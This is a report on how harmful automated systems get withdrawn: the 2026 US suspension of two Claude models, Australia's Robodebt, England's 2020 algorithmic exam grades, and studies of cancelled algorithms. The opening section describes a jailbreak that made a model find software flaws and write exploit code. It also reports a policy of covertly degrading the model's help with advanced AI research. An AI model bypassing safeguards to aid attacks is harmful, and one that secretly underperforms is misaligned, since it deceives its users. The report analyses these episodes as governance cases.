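In June 2026 the US government forced the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 before anyone had publicly shown that they had done harm. Anthropic, a US company, had released both on 9 June. They share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that about 200 firms had access to Mythos that month.

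The directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using both models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. It could not block only some users, whereas an EU trading firm must be able to cancel individual orders. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

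The government cited national security but gave no details in its letter, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that officials already feared hackers could use Mythos to find flaws in important computer networks. The immediate cause was a report from researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider. They had found a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards, that made Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) adds that the government was concerned that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China.

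Anthropic disputed the danger in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It reported that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison.

Access returned in stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed more than 100 US institutions to use Mythos 5, citing "appropriate safeguards" and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on release standards. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that he ended the licence requirement for both models on 30 June. Fable 5 began returning worldwide on 1 July, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organisations for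 the time being.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic had also promised the government early access to its most powerful models for testing, prompt reports of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It is unclear which of these promises the government required.

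The Commerce Department had relied on a 2018 export-control law. This appeared to be a significant new use of such powers on AI, according to a letter to the department, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases but wanted a transparent process set out in law. (The EU has its own powers over general-purpose models under the AI Act.)

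### What the suspension cost, and what it may have prevented

The suspension was a precaution, and it doesn't show how much harm was averted. When the order arrived, Anthropic knew of no jailbreak of Fable 5 that had led to a harmful result. If its comparison with other models is right, the shutdown averted little, because an attacker could have used one of those models instead. The shutdown may have averted a lot if the technique would have led to more dangerous abilities that weaker models lack. The formula for harmful decisions before shutdown requires the share of decisions that are harmful, and there is no credible estimate of that share for Fable 5.

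There is more evidence of the drawbacks, though it is mostly complaints. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported that the shutdown frustrated customers across the cybersecurity and technology sectors. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that companies using Fable 5 in their own software might suffer interruptions even if all their staff were American. It advised them to check internal tools, sales platforms and customer workflows for connections to the two models, which suggests that some companies did not know where they were using them. Fortune (2026) reported that the order unsettled businesses in Europe that had played no part in the dispute. Some problems continued after access returned, because the new classifier blocked harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

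The damage would probably have been greater if the order had come later. Fable 5 had been available for three days, so few customers could have reorganised their work around it, and they could still use older Claude models. GPT-4o's users had more than a year to become dependent on it. A government that may need to stop a model therefore has a reason to do so soon after release, although it is likely to have the least evidence of harm then.

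### Changes that customers can't see

A company that can replace a model for everyone at once can also alter it without customers noticing. Anthropic's original policy for Fable 5 was to identify requests related to developing the most advanced language models and make the model less effective at them without telling the user. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, noted that this policy was tucked away in the model's technical documentation. After an outcry, the company apologised and agreed to make the limits visible. Fortune (2026) reported that developers had complained earlier in the year that unannounced changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had made it worse. In September 2025, an OpenAI executive confirmed that ChatGPT could also switch to a different model in the middle of a sensitive conversation,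 regardless of which model the user had selected.

*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) describes a more general problem called silent degradation. A model's answers get worse because its supplier has changed it or it now handles different cases, but they still arrive on time and in the expected format. In Shelby's example, a lender expands into a new group of customers, and its credit model's decisions get steadily worse. No one would think of switching the model off, because it still scores every application promptly and the monitoring screens show no problem.

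Shelby wants firms to decide in advance how inaccurate a model can become before they treat it as failed. They can check its accuracy by regularly testing it on cases with known answers. Shelby acknowledges that this is harder with a hosted model, because the customer can't see inside it and the supplier may change the version without notice. If the supplier also offers a dated version that stays the same, the customer can test a new version before moving to it. OpenAI did this for earlier versions of GPT-4o, but Wu reports that it never published a fixed copy of the later version that ChatGPT users knew, and that it removed the regularly updated one from the API on 17 February 2026.

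### Fallbacks that exist only on paper

Rules for trustworthy AI mostly concern whether a system is safe, fair and well documented. Shelby points out that a firm can satisfy all of them and still be unable to keep operating if its supplier withdraws the model. UK financial regulators already require firms to set a limit on how much disruption each important service can tolerate, and to stay within it during severe but plausible failures. Shelby proposes that firms treat AI models the same way. They would list every model a service relies on, including any inside products they have bought, and sort them into four tiers.

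| Tier | Importance to the service | If the firm loses the model | What the firm should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Nothing can take over | Tell the board, plan an exit and make it possible to change models |
| 2 | High | Another model or a simpler process can take over | Rehearse the change regularly |
| 3 | Low | Nothing can take over | Limit its use and watch that it does not become important |
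| 4 | Low | Another model can take over | Monitor it as usual |

Shelby's central claim is that a fallback is not a control if the firm has documented it but not resourced it. If people are to take over from a model, the firm has to keep enough staff who remember how to do the work without it, and they have to practise. A bank that uses an AI assistant to answer customers belongs in tier 2 while its call centre can still handle the calls. If it cuts the call centre to save money, it moves towards tier 1, even if its written plan stays the same. A bank that replaces its old rules for spotting suspicious payments with an AI model, then scraps them, is already in tier 1.

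A fallback can also fail because it depends on the same supplier. In June 2026, a customer that had planned to replace Fable 5 with Mythos 5 would have lost both, while one that had tested an older Claude model could have carried on. Shelby recommends building software so that a firm can switch to another supplier, and counting how many services depend on each one. Being able to switch would have helped many of Anthropic's customers, but possibly not those who needed the newest models, because when OpenAI released its latest model, GPT-5.6, on 26 June, it did so only to partners the US government had approved.

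Shelby's examples are invented, and the paper offers no evidence that firms using the framework recover faster. It also barely covers cost, which is probably the main reason firms neglect their fallbacks. A call centre that can take every call at short notice costs nearly as much as it did before the bank introduced the assistant, which it may have bought to save that money. Keeping only enough trained staff for urgent cases would be cheaper, as long as the firm has decided beforehand which cases can wait.

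## Robodebt: years between the first warnings and the shutdown

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme called Robodebt to claim back welfare payments it thought it had overpaid. Government lawyers had warned before the scheme started that its method of calculation might be unlawful. The government demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people without a proper legal basis. It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to Murphy (2021), the judge in the class action *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*.

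A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, reported on the scheme in July 2023. Its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes how the government defended Robodebt for almost three years after the harm became public. Australian ministers could have ended the scheme with an announcement, as one of them eventually did, whereas Knight Capital's staff wanted to stop their losses but did not know how.

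### How income averaging created debts

Two departments shared responsibility for the scheme. The Department of Human Services ran Robodebt and paid benefits through a programme called Centrelink. The Department of Social Services was in charge of welfare policy and law.

Australian law bases income support on what a person earns in each fortnight. Recipients reported their earnings to Centrelink every two weeks, while employers reported a total to the tax office, often for a whole year. Robodebt compared the two and, when they differed, sent a letter asking the recipient to confirm or correct the employer's figure online. If the recipient did not reply, or confirmed the total, the system used income averaging, which divided the total evenly among all the fortnights in the period the employer had given.

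Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the next 13 fortnights on benefits with no earnings. She reports this correctly. Her employer reports A$13,000 for the year, and averaging assigns A$500 to each of the 26 fortnights. She appears to have hidden A$500 of earnings in every fortnight she was on benefits.

The size of the debt depends on the benefit rules. Under an invented rule, simpler than the real ones, a recipient loses 50 cents of benefit for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight. The system would then calculate an overpayment of A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 in total, even though she owes nothing. Human Services could also add a 10% penalty, which would bring the demand to A$2,860.

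Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount throughout the period. It would also have worked in this example if the employer had given the exact dates of the job, because all the income would then have fallen before she claimed benefits. But employers only had to name the financial year. People on benefits often have casual or seasonal work, so the method was least reliable for the people to whom the government applied it. (It could also make a debt too small.)

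Human Services had used averaging before, but only as a last resort. The Acting Commonwealth Ombudsman reported in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017) that the older process found about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and that staff investigated the 20,000 that looked most serious. They contacted each recipient and, if necessary, used legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. Under Robodebt, Human Services stopped asking employers and expected to review about 783,000 cases in 2016–17.

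Glenn's report includes six people whose debts fell sharply when staff reassessed them. The original demands totalled A$20,597 and the corrected ones A$1,717. One man, a casual security guard, had confirmed his annual income online because the figure was correct, and received a bill for A$3,777 even though he owed nothing. These people had complained, so their cases were probably worse than average. Some of the 433,000 had been overpaid, though nobody knows how many. When Glenn asked, Human Services said it had not modelled how often averaging would make debts too large.

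### From legal advice to refunds

The dates below come mainly from the Royal Commission's overview. Some details of the launch come from Glenn, and some details of the court case come from Murphy.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at Social Services advise that averaging may conflict with the law |
| February 2015 | Officials tell ministers that the plan would need a change in the law |
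| March 2015 | Officials draft a version for Cabinet that omits averaging and denies that the law must change |
| July 2015 | After a pilot, staff begin applying the new approach by hand, eventually to 100,000 cases |
| September 2016 | Human Services launches the online system fully and sends 20,000 letters a week |
| December 2016 – January 2017 | Journalists report wrong debts and a suicide, and the national council of welfare charities explains the error to the minister |
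| March 2017 | A tribunal member rules that debts based on averaging are unlawful |
| April 2017 | The Ombudsman publishes his review |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm advises, in a draft, that the law does not permit averaging |
| March 2019 | The government's own solicitors advise that averaging has no legal basis |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, a senior legal adviser to the government, reaches a similar conclusion |
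| 19 November 2019 | A minister announces that averaged income alone will no longer create debts |
| 27 November 2019 | The government accepts a Federal Court declaration that one such debt was invalid |
| May 2020 | The government announces refunds |

Robodebt's first harmful decisions date from around mid-2015. The Royal Commission concluded that the scheme's unfairness, cruelty and probable illegality were apparent by the start of 2017. These dates imply a detection delay of about 18 months and a decision delay of about 34 months. The execution delay was probably short, since staff only had to stop treating averaged income as proof of a debt.

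The clock could also start in February 2015, when ministers learned that the plan would need new legislation. Arguably, there was then no delay in detecting the scheme's illegality, and the whole period of more than four years was decision delay. The later date fits the definition better, because being warned about the law is different from knowing that people are receiving false debts. Either way, decision delay made up well over half of the time.

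Most of the 433,000 victims probably received their debts after the problem was public. By 27 January 2017, the online system had used averaging to create debts for 99,404 people, and staff had worked through another 100,000 cases by hand. Even if every case handled by staff had produced an unlawful debt for a different person, the two groups together would make up less than half of the victims.

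### What kept the scheme running

The government had already budgeted for Robodebt's savings. In May 2015 it expected a package of welfare measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt, and it later extended the scheme to five more years of past benefits. Relying on promised savings is a form of institutional dependence, but it differs from the one that delayed Arkansas, where the state had no other way of allocating home care ready. Human Services still knew how to review cases by hand, and pausing Robodebt would not have interrupted anyone's benefits, though some real overpayments would have gone uncollected for a while.

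By those standards, few public systems would have been easier to switch off. But returning to 20,000 manual reviews a year would have meant giving up about 97% of the planned reviews and most of the expected savings. The government depended on the online system for those savings as soon as it published its budget, before the system had sent any letters. This dependence did not have to build up gradually as staff left and skills faded.

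The projected savings were never realistic. Officials had assumed that hundreds of thousands of old discrepancies meant hundreds of thousands of debts, although staff had already reviewed the most serious cases from each year and had probably recovered most of the money. The online system then worked so badly that Human Services had to hire many temporary staff to answer questions. The government kept the scheme going even after it became clear that it would never reach its target.

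Ministers had also committed themselves publicly. In January 2015 the new Minister for Social Services, Scott Morrison, promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". The Royal Commission found that officials knew what he wanted and that a sense of pressure spread down through management. A second judge, Beach (2026), later quoted these findings at length in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. When the scheme drew bad press two years later, the Minister for Human Services, Alan Tudge, used information about welfare recipients in the media to distract from its problems and discourage criticism, which the Commission called an abuse of power. After that, stopping the scheme would have meant admitting that the critics were right.

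Robodebt also required recipients to prove they did not owe money. In the 2015 pilot, only about 40% of people made contact after the first letter. Some letters went to addresses people had left years before. Human Services left its compliance team's telephone number out of the letters so that people would have to use the website. That website had told recipients to keep payslips for six months, but the department now asked for details of jobs from up to five years earlier, including some with employers that had since closed. Anyone who could not supply these details received a debt based on averaging.

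Requiring people to disprove their debts helped to conceal errors as well as cause them. When somebody paid a false debt because she couldn't find her payslips, the department recorded a successful recovery. An error showed up only if the person had the records, time and confidence to dispute the debt.

Officials had several opportunities to act on legal advice, and each time they avoided doing so. The Royal Commission did not believe that anyone closely involved could have thought the March 2015 version no longer relied on averaging. In early 2017 Social Services obtained a new opinion from one of its own lawyers, which allowed averaging "as a last resort" but cited no supporting law or case. The outside firm's contrary advice of August 2018 stayed in draft, and nobody acted on it.

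In 2019 a recipient named Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court. Human Services recalculated the debt as zero in the hope that the case would end, rather than defend averaging and obtain a ruling. At the suggestion of the government's solicitors, it also asked for the Solicitor-General's opinion. That opinion and a second court case, Amato, finally changed the government's position.

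### The reviews that left it in place

The Ombudsman's office, which investigates complaints against the Australian government, received 331 complaints about these debts between November 2016 and March 2017, according to an answer published by the Parliament of Australia. Glenn's review of April 2017 was the most thorough check yet by anyone outside the two departments. He criticised the confusing letters, poor planning and demand for old payslips, among other things, but wrote that he was satisfied the debts were accurate on the information available to Human Services.

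That was true only in the sense that the system applied its rules correctly. The rules were wrong, because an annual total is not evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight. Glenn had checked the calculation against the department's own criteria, and that kind of audit cannot reveal a fault in the criteria.

Glenn was also reassured that about 20% of people who received a letter turned out to have no debt once they had explained the discrepancy, roughly the same share as under the manual process. Critics had called this an error rate. Glenn rightly objected that it did not measure errors, but it was also a poor reason for confidence, because people who never replied could not be among the 20%. The system gave them a debt whether or not they owed one. Under the manual process, staff would have asked these people's employers for payroll records.

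Glenn came close to proposing a decisive test when he suggested that Human Services check a sizeable sample of debts, including those of people who had not responded. He also suggested that it reconsider who should bear the risk when information was missing, and recommended a full evaluation before the scheme expanded. Ministers and officials instead cited his report for the next two years as proof that Robodebt was lawful and appropriate. The danger of a weak audit is that it can become a reason to dismiss further complaints, as this one did.

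Social Services had not answered the Ombudsman honestly. It sent him its favourable new legal opinion but not the advice from 2014. When he asked for earlier advice, officials provided it with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* (March 2026) concluded that Serena Wilson, then a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled him. Even so, the Royal Commission thought the department's explanation unconvincing, and the Ombudsman decided not to raise the legal question in his report.

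The Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) followed up in April 2019 and reported "significant progress" on the 2017 recommendations. Shortly before, the government's own solicitors had advised that averaging had no legal basis. The Royal Commission found that Human Services had persuaded the Ombudsman's office to leave legality out of that report too.

Recipients could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviews government decisions. One of its members, the law professor Terry Carney, ruled in March 2017, and four more times that year, that debts based on averaging were unlawful. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, there were 431 cases in which, because a debt came from averaging, the tribunal was not satisfied that it was accurate. The tribunal accepted averaging in another 114 decisions, but the Royal Commission found that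 it had not considered the relevant law in them.

After each of these defeats, Human Services followed the tribunal's instructions for the person who had appealed but continued to use averaging for everyone else. The first level of the tribunal sat in private and did not publish its decisions. An appeal to the second level would have made the cases public, so the departments could avoid publicity by not appealing. A senior official who ran the internal reviews of welfare decisions admitted that she had never read one of the main rulings from 2017 (The New Daily, *Official never read key robodebt ruling*, 2023).

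### Which safeguard could have stopped it

A faster off switch would have made almost no difference. The best opportunity came before the launch, when the government could have dropped the plan at little cost. An impact assessment would have had to cover whether the law allowed averaging and what would happen to people who did not answer their letters. Lawyers at Social Services had already dealt with the first question, and the pilot gave a good idea of the answer to the second.

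The people who wanted the scheme also decided what Cabinet would read about it. If they had written an impact assessment, they might well have left averaging out of that too. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that officials attach any advice about the need for new legislation to a budget proposal, and state whether the government's solicitors agree with that advice. This would probably have had the best chance of any safeguard of stopping the scheme. Ministers would have had to ask Parliament to change the benefit rules retrospectively, and the Commission expected that both Parliament and the public would have objected.

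An audit could easily have exposed the inaccuracy by comparing the averages with real payslips for a few hundred people. An audit during the manual phase, before the system began sending 20,000 letters a week, might have prevented most of the harm. By 2017, it would have added to evidence that the government already had and was ignoring. The Commission also proposed a body with power to monitor and audit automated decisions, but its recommendation does not mention a power to stop them, which the Ombudsman would have needed.

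Monitoring has the same weakness. Human Services could have tracked how often a reassessment reduced a debt, and agreed in advance to suspend the scheme if the rate passed a set level. That might have worked in the autumn of 2016, before ministers had spent weeks defending the scheme in public. Without a binding threshold, a worrying figure would have gone to the same managers who disregarded the tribunal.

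After the launch, the tribunal offered the best chance of stopping the scheme early. The Royal Commission recommended that the tribunal's successor publish important welfare decisions and that the departments bring them to the attention of senior staff. If Human Services had been obliged either to appeal against Carney's first ruling or to apply it to everyone, a court might have settled the scheme's legality in 2017 or 2018. Publication alone might not have been enough, since newspaper reports had achieved little, but a legal ruling is harder for a minister to dismiss than a complaint.

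A court ruling does not always stop a system immediately either. South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant is a small monthly payment for adults with almost no income. The country's social security agency vets applicants automatically by checking official databases and the money that enters their bank accounts. In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria held this vetting invalid, after the Institute for Economic Justice and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged it. The government sought to appeal. South African law normally suspends a ruling until an appeal is over, so the agency could lawfully keep vetting applicants this way, and it appears to have done so. The judgment gave no immediate help to people the agency wrongly refused during that time.

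### Refunds, settlements and findings on officials

The announcement of November 2019 did not cancel the debts Robodebt had already created. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose the main claim in the class action, which sought the return of money the government had no right to keep. The government then promised to refund what people had paid and to write off the rest. It had returned A$707.9 million by the time it settled the case.

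That first settlement, which Murphy approved in June 2021, added A$112 million including legal costs. It mostly compensated people for the time they had been without their money. Murphy saw little evidence at that stage that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought incompetence the likelier explanation. The Royal Commission then released thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Two members of the class action used them to argue that officials had known of the illegality or had been recklessly indifferent to it.

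The government agreed to a second settlement in September 2025, before any court had decided that question. Beach approved it on 23 June 2026. It provides A$475 million in compensation, or up to A$548.5 million including legal and administrative costs. Most eligible people can choose between a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750 and an individual assessment that may bring them more. Close relatives and partners can also claim if they developed a psychiatric illness because of a death that a Robodebt contributed to.

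According to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), about 125,000 people have registered for a share of the settlement, and the scheme's total cost to the government is more than A$2.4 billion. The administrators expect to make the last payments by the end of July 2028, more than eight years after the shutdown.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. It found that two of them, Wilson and Mark Withnell, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services in 2015 while officials were preparing the proposal for Cabinet. The Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer either of them to prosecutors, because a criminal court could not hear the main admissions they had made during the investigation.

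The Royal Commission had found that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled by failing to ask why the legal advice seemed to have changed. The anti-corruption body did not find him corrupt. AAP's *Two found corrupt over robodebt but Morrison cleared* reported that the body attributed his failure to realise the advice was misleading to shortcomings in the departments.

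## What remains after withdrawal: the 2020 exam grades and studies of cancelled systems

After an organisation switches off an algorithm, the harm it caused lasts until somebody reverses it, as the Australian government eventually tried to do with its Robodebt refunds. England's exam regulator acted much faster in August 2020. Four days after students received A-level grades set by its algorithm, the regulator withdrew the algorithm and raised every grade that was lower than the teacher's assessment.

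### How Ofqual set grades without exams

Students in England normally take A-level exams at 18, and universities use the results to decide whom to admit. In March 2020 the Education Secretary, Gavin Williamson, cancelled that summer's exams because of the coronavirus pandemic. He asked the regulator, Ofqual, to have grades calculated instead and to keep the share of students getting each grade about the same as in other years.

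Ofqual asked teachers for the grade each student would most likely have achieved and for a ranking of the students in each subject. The teachers' grades were generous, according to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020). They would have made 13.9% of A-level grades an A*, the top grade, compared with 7.7% in 2019. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had generally predicted how students would do on a good day. Ofqual trusted the rankings more because research suggests teachers are better at comparing students than at forecasting their results.

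For most classes, the model therefore used the teacher's ranking but not the teacher's grades. It started with the distribution of the school's grades in the subject in recent years, and adjusted it if this year's students had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors. It then assigned the resulting grades in rank order. One of Ofqual's examples is a school with 89 results in a subject over three years, including six A*s and four fails. Without adjustment, a class of 30 there would get about two A*s and one fail. The student ranked last would probably fail, even if the teacher had predicted a pass.

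No statistical method works well on very small groups, so Ofqual gave more weight to teachers' grades where a school had fewer than 15 students in a subject. In *Written statement from Chair of Ofqual to the Education Select Committee*, Roger Taylor, Ofqual's chair, acknowledged that this benefited private schools in particular. Ofqual had known about the problem but found no solution.

### Why Ofqual's checks gave no warning

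Ofqual compared 11 methods on results from 2019. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, excluding schools with fewer than ten entrants, the method it chose predicted more than 90% of students' results to within one grade. Ofqual also compared outcomes by characteristics including sex, ethnicity and deprivation, and found no evidence that the process had introduced bias.

The accuracy test was lenient because a prediction could be one grade out and still pass, and one grade can decide whether a student gets into university. The test also assumed that schools had ranked their students correctly. The bias checks compared groups, so they could not show whether the model had treated any particular student fairly.

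Ofqual knew that the model could mark down bright students at schools with poor past results. Taylor estimated that this affected about 0.2% of grades, which for A levels alone would be roughly 1,600 out of 800,000. Ofqual could not tell in advance which of these grades were wrong, and relied on appeals to correct them. But the model had lowered almost 40% of A-level results, according to a Guardian report cited in *Beyond "Fairness"* (2021). Ofqual believed most of these reductions corrected generous grading by teachers. Nobody can say how many were mistakes, because the exams never took place.

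Critics disagree about what was unfair. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025) accepts that it was reasonable to adjust for how a school's predictions had compared with its results in the past. It argues that the unfairness lay in tying individual grades so closely to the school's record, when a grade is supposed to reflect individual achievement. *Beyond "Fairness"* objects to using past results to set important grades at all, because a model that does so will reproduce past inequalities even if it passes a test of fairness between groups. Taylor also doubted that a better algorithm would have been much more acceptable. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had all withdrawn similar models, and he concluded that students would not accept a grade they had no chance to influence.

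If he is right, more testing for accuracy and bias would not have prevented the crisis. Consultation did not reveal the problem either. When Ofqual asked for views on its aims for the standardisation, 89% of respondents agreed with them. People may have found the aims easy to support before they saw what the method would do to a particular student. Ofqual published its detailed explanation of the method on 13 August, the day students got their results (Ofqual, *Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020), so outsiders could not test the final version on sample cases beforehand.

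### Withdrawn in four days

The day before results came out, Ofqual's *Response to the Secretary of State's announcement of 12 August 2020* (2020) called the approach "the fairest way" of letting students move on. Protests followed the results. On 15 August, Ofqual published criteria for using mock-exam grades in appeals and then retracted them, as a questioner at a UK Parliament committee hearing later pointed out. In *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual* on 17 August, Taylor (2020) apologised and announced that each student would get the teacher's grade or the calculated one, whichever was higher. The next day, Williamson's *2020 Statement on GCSE and A-Level Results* said the process had caused more unfairness than appeals could reasonably resolve.

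The withdrawal came too late to prevent any harmful decisions about A-level students, because Ofqual had already issued all their grades on one day. It could only help them by reversing those decisions. Younger students, who take GCSE exams at 16, never received the model's lower grades because their results were not due until later in the week of the withdrawal.

Ofqual could replace the grades quickly because teachers had already submitted more than five million grades and rankings in June, and the exam boards only had to send the teachers' grades back to schools. The harm was also obvious, because students all over the country opened their results on the same morning and could compare them with what their teachers had expected. Someone who is wrongly told they owe a debt, or whose job application is rejected, usually doesn't know how many others are in the same position. The reversal probably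 cost the government little money too, and no student had a reason to oppose it because students kept whichever grade was higher.

A student who missed a university offer on 13 August got the grade back four days later but not necessarily the place, which the university could have given to someone else. Taylor acknowledged that the episode had disrupted admissions, and he expected it to affect the following year's students, who would compete for the same opportunities with people holding more generous grades. After the reversal, two equally good students could again get different grades because one had a stricter teacher, which was the problem the model was supposed to solve.

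### Traces of the algorithm in the teachers' grades

The algorithm may have influenced even the teachers' grades. Students in more than 160 countries take A levels set by UK exam boards, and in 2020 the boards calculated grades abroad in a similar way. For *The Algorithmic Imprint* (2022), Ehsan, Singh and colleagues interviewed 33 students and 14 teachers in Bangladesh about what happened there.

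The boards had told these teachers to rank their students without ties, however similar two students were, because the model needed a strict order. All the teachers Ehsan and colleagues asked said they would have graded differently without the ranking. When the boards dropped the calculation on 17 August, they went back to the teachers' grades, and nobody assessed the students again. One teacher said that "the ghost of the algorithm is still there". The researchers use the term algorithmic imprint for the effects that an algorithm leaves in data, working practices and people's lives after its owner stops using it.

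Local habits made the grades even less reliable. Many Bangladeshi students do most of their work in the last month or two before the exams, and teachers mark mock exams harshly to make them study harder. Some teachers expected the algorithm to allow for this and raise students' marks, but it did not. The reversal only restored the grades teachers had submitted, including any that were harsh.

Interviews cannot show how large the effect was. Ehsan and colleagues spoke mostly to people in Dhaka, began at least ten months after the results, and introduced the idea of an imprint before asking people to reflect on it. None of the 33 students ended with a lower grade after the reversal. The study does, however, show a weakness in the common fallback of replacing an algorithm's output with the human judgements collected as its input. The algorithm's requirements may already have shaped those judgements.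 Teachers in England also had to rank their students, but Ehsan and colleagues did not ask them the same question.

### How other systems came to an end

Few systems end as quickly as Ofqual's. Of the 40 algorithms that Johnson and colleagues examined, owners had abandoned 24 by the time of the study. The campaigns against them tended to go through six phases, although some skipped a phase or went back to an earlier one:

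- **Discovery:** people learn that the algorithm exists, or that it does harm.
- **Diagnosis:** critics collect evidence about how it works and whom it affects.
- **Dissemination:** they publicise what they have found.
- **Dialogue:** the owner answers them, which may mean denying everything.
- **Decision:** the owner, a court or a legislature decides whether to keep, repair or abandon the algorithm.
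- **Death:** the owner stops using it, and the people it harmed seek redress.

Much of the detection delay can occur in the first three phases, before critics get the attention of somebody who can stop the algorithm. The length of this delay varies widely. Two days after an activist posted screenshots of harmful dieting advice from Tessa, the US National Eating Disorders Association's chatbot, the association announced that it would shut the chatbot down. In October 2021, Human Rights Watch began investigating an algorithm used in Jordan to allocate cash assistance. It published its findings in June 2023, but the government was still using the algorithm when Johnson and colleagues wrote.

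Most of the abandoned systems ended because their owners chose to stop. When a court or government agency had to force the owner to stop, the decision always took much longer, often several years. The courts may not have caused the delay, because owners who are willing to stop tend to do so before a case reaches judgment, which leaves courts with the most stubborn ones. Some owners repaired their systems instead, as the software company Epic did when it redesigned its sepsis prediction model for hospitals.

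Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, found 61 government systems that agencies had paused or cancelled in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. Three ended during development and nine after a trial. Another 18 were bans or moratoriums, mostly on facial recognition, that appeared to come before any use. The remaining 31 ended after agencies had started using them. Critical or investigative press coverage played a part in 17 of those 31 cases, and 18 ended as a result of an official review or legal challenge, so at least four involved both.

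The most common factor in the 61 cancellations was the government's own concern about whether the system worked, which contributed to 31 of them. Criticism or protest by civil society groups contributed to 26, critical press investigations to 24 and legal action to 19. Nine of the legal actions were city council votes to ban a technology, not lawsuits. The figure for government concern is fairly encouraging, because an agency can find out whether a system works without waiting for the people it harms to organise. The German state of Baden-Württemberg invited an independent review of PRECOBS, a predictive policing system, during a trial, and the findings informed its decision not to go ahead.

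Neither study can show how often harmful systems get stopped. Redden and colleagues looked only for cancelled systems, using experts' suggestions, keyword searches and published documents, and did most of their research in 2020. Johnson and colleagues included 16 systems that were still in use, but they chose cases with plenty of public material and searched in English. They also counted a product as abandoned if even one customer had dropped it, so their finding that 24 of 40 systems were abandoned does not mean that efforts to stop harmful systems succeed 60% of the time.

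Both teams relied partly on news reports to find their cases, which may make journalists look more important than they are. Systems that an agency quietly dropped are likely to be missing, as are those whose victims never found out about them. The studies also share some cases, such as the predictive policing software PredPol, so they should not count as independent evidence.

### Who got anything back

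Ofqual changed the decisions it had already made, which most system owners in Johnson and colleagues' cases never did. As far as the researchers know, no employer went back to the résumés that an abandoned hiring algorithm had rejected. Cases in three US states had very different outcomes.

| State | What the algorithm did | How it ended | Redress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas | Set hours of home care for disabled people | A court ruled against it after three years | $460,000 to three people who sued, but nothing for hundreds of others |
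| Idaho | Cut budgets for home care | Lawyers won a settlement after several years | People whose budgets had been cut kept their original ones |
| Oregon | Scored the risk of child maltreatment | The state dropped it two weeks after a critical Associated Press story | No closed investigation reopened, as far as the researchers know |

Oregon had piloted its algorithm for four years before the story appeared. A US senator immediately asked the department about racial bias, and that was enough to end the algorithm's use. In Idaho, the claimants' lawyers worked for 2,000 hours and spent more than $40,000 on expert advice. Oregon's shutdown was far quicker and cheaper, but Idaho's settlement did much more for the people affected. One likely reason is that a settlement has to specify what the claimants will get, whereas an agency that stops voluntarily can just announce that it has stopped. A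 lawsuit may still help only the people who bring it, which left out most of those affected in Arkansas.

Few of the owners paid compensation, and none offered redress for psychological or other non-material harm. The Dutch government was one of the few that paid. Between 2013 and 2019, its tax authority used an algorithm to flag childcare benefit claims as possible fraud, and it wrongly accused about 26,000 families. Johnson and colleagues report that each family received €30,000. The payments were slow, however, and Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, cites government reports from 2021 that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received any. Payment also cannot reverse the more than 1,600 instances in which youth-protection services removed children from their homes as an indirect result of the debts.

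### Records, routines and lost skills

Some of what a withdrawn system leaves behind stays inside the organisation. Frimpong calls these remains "AI debris" and divides them into six types, each with a question an auditor could try to answer.

| Type of debris | What is left | Question for an auditor |
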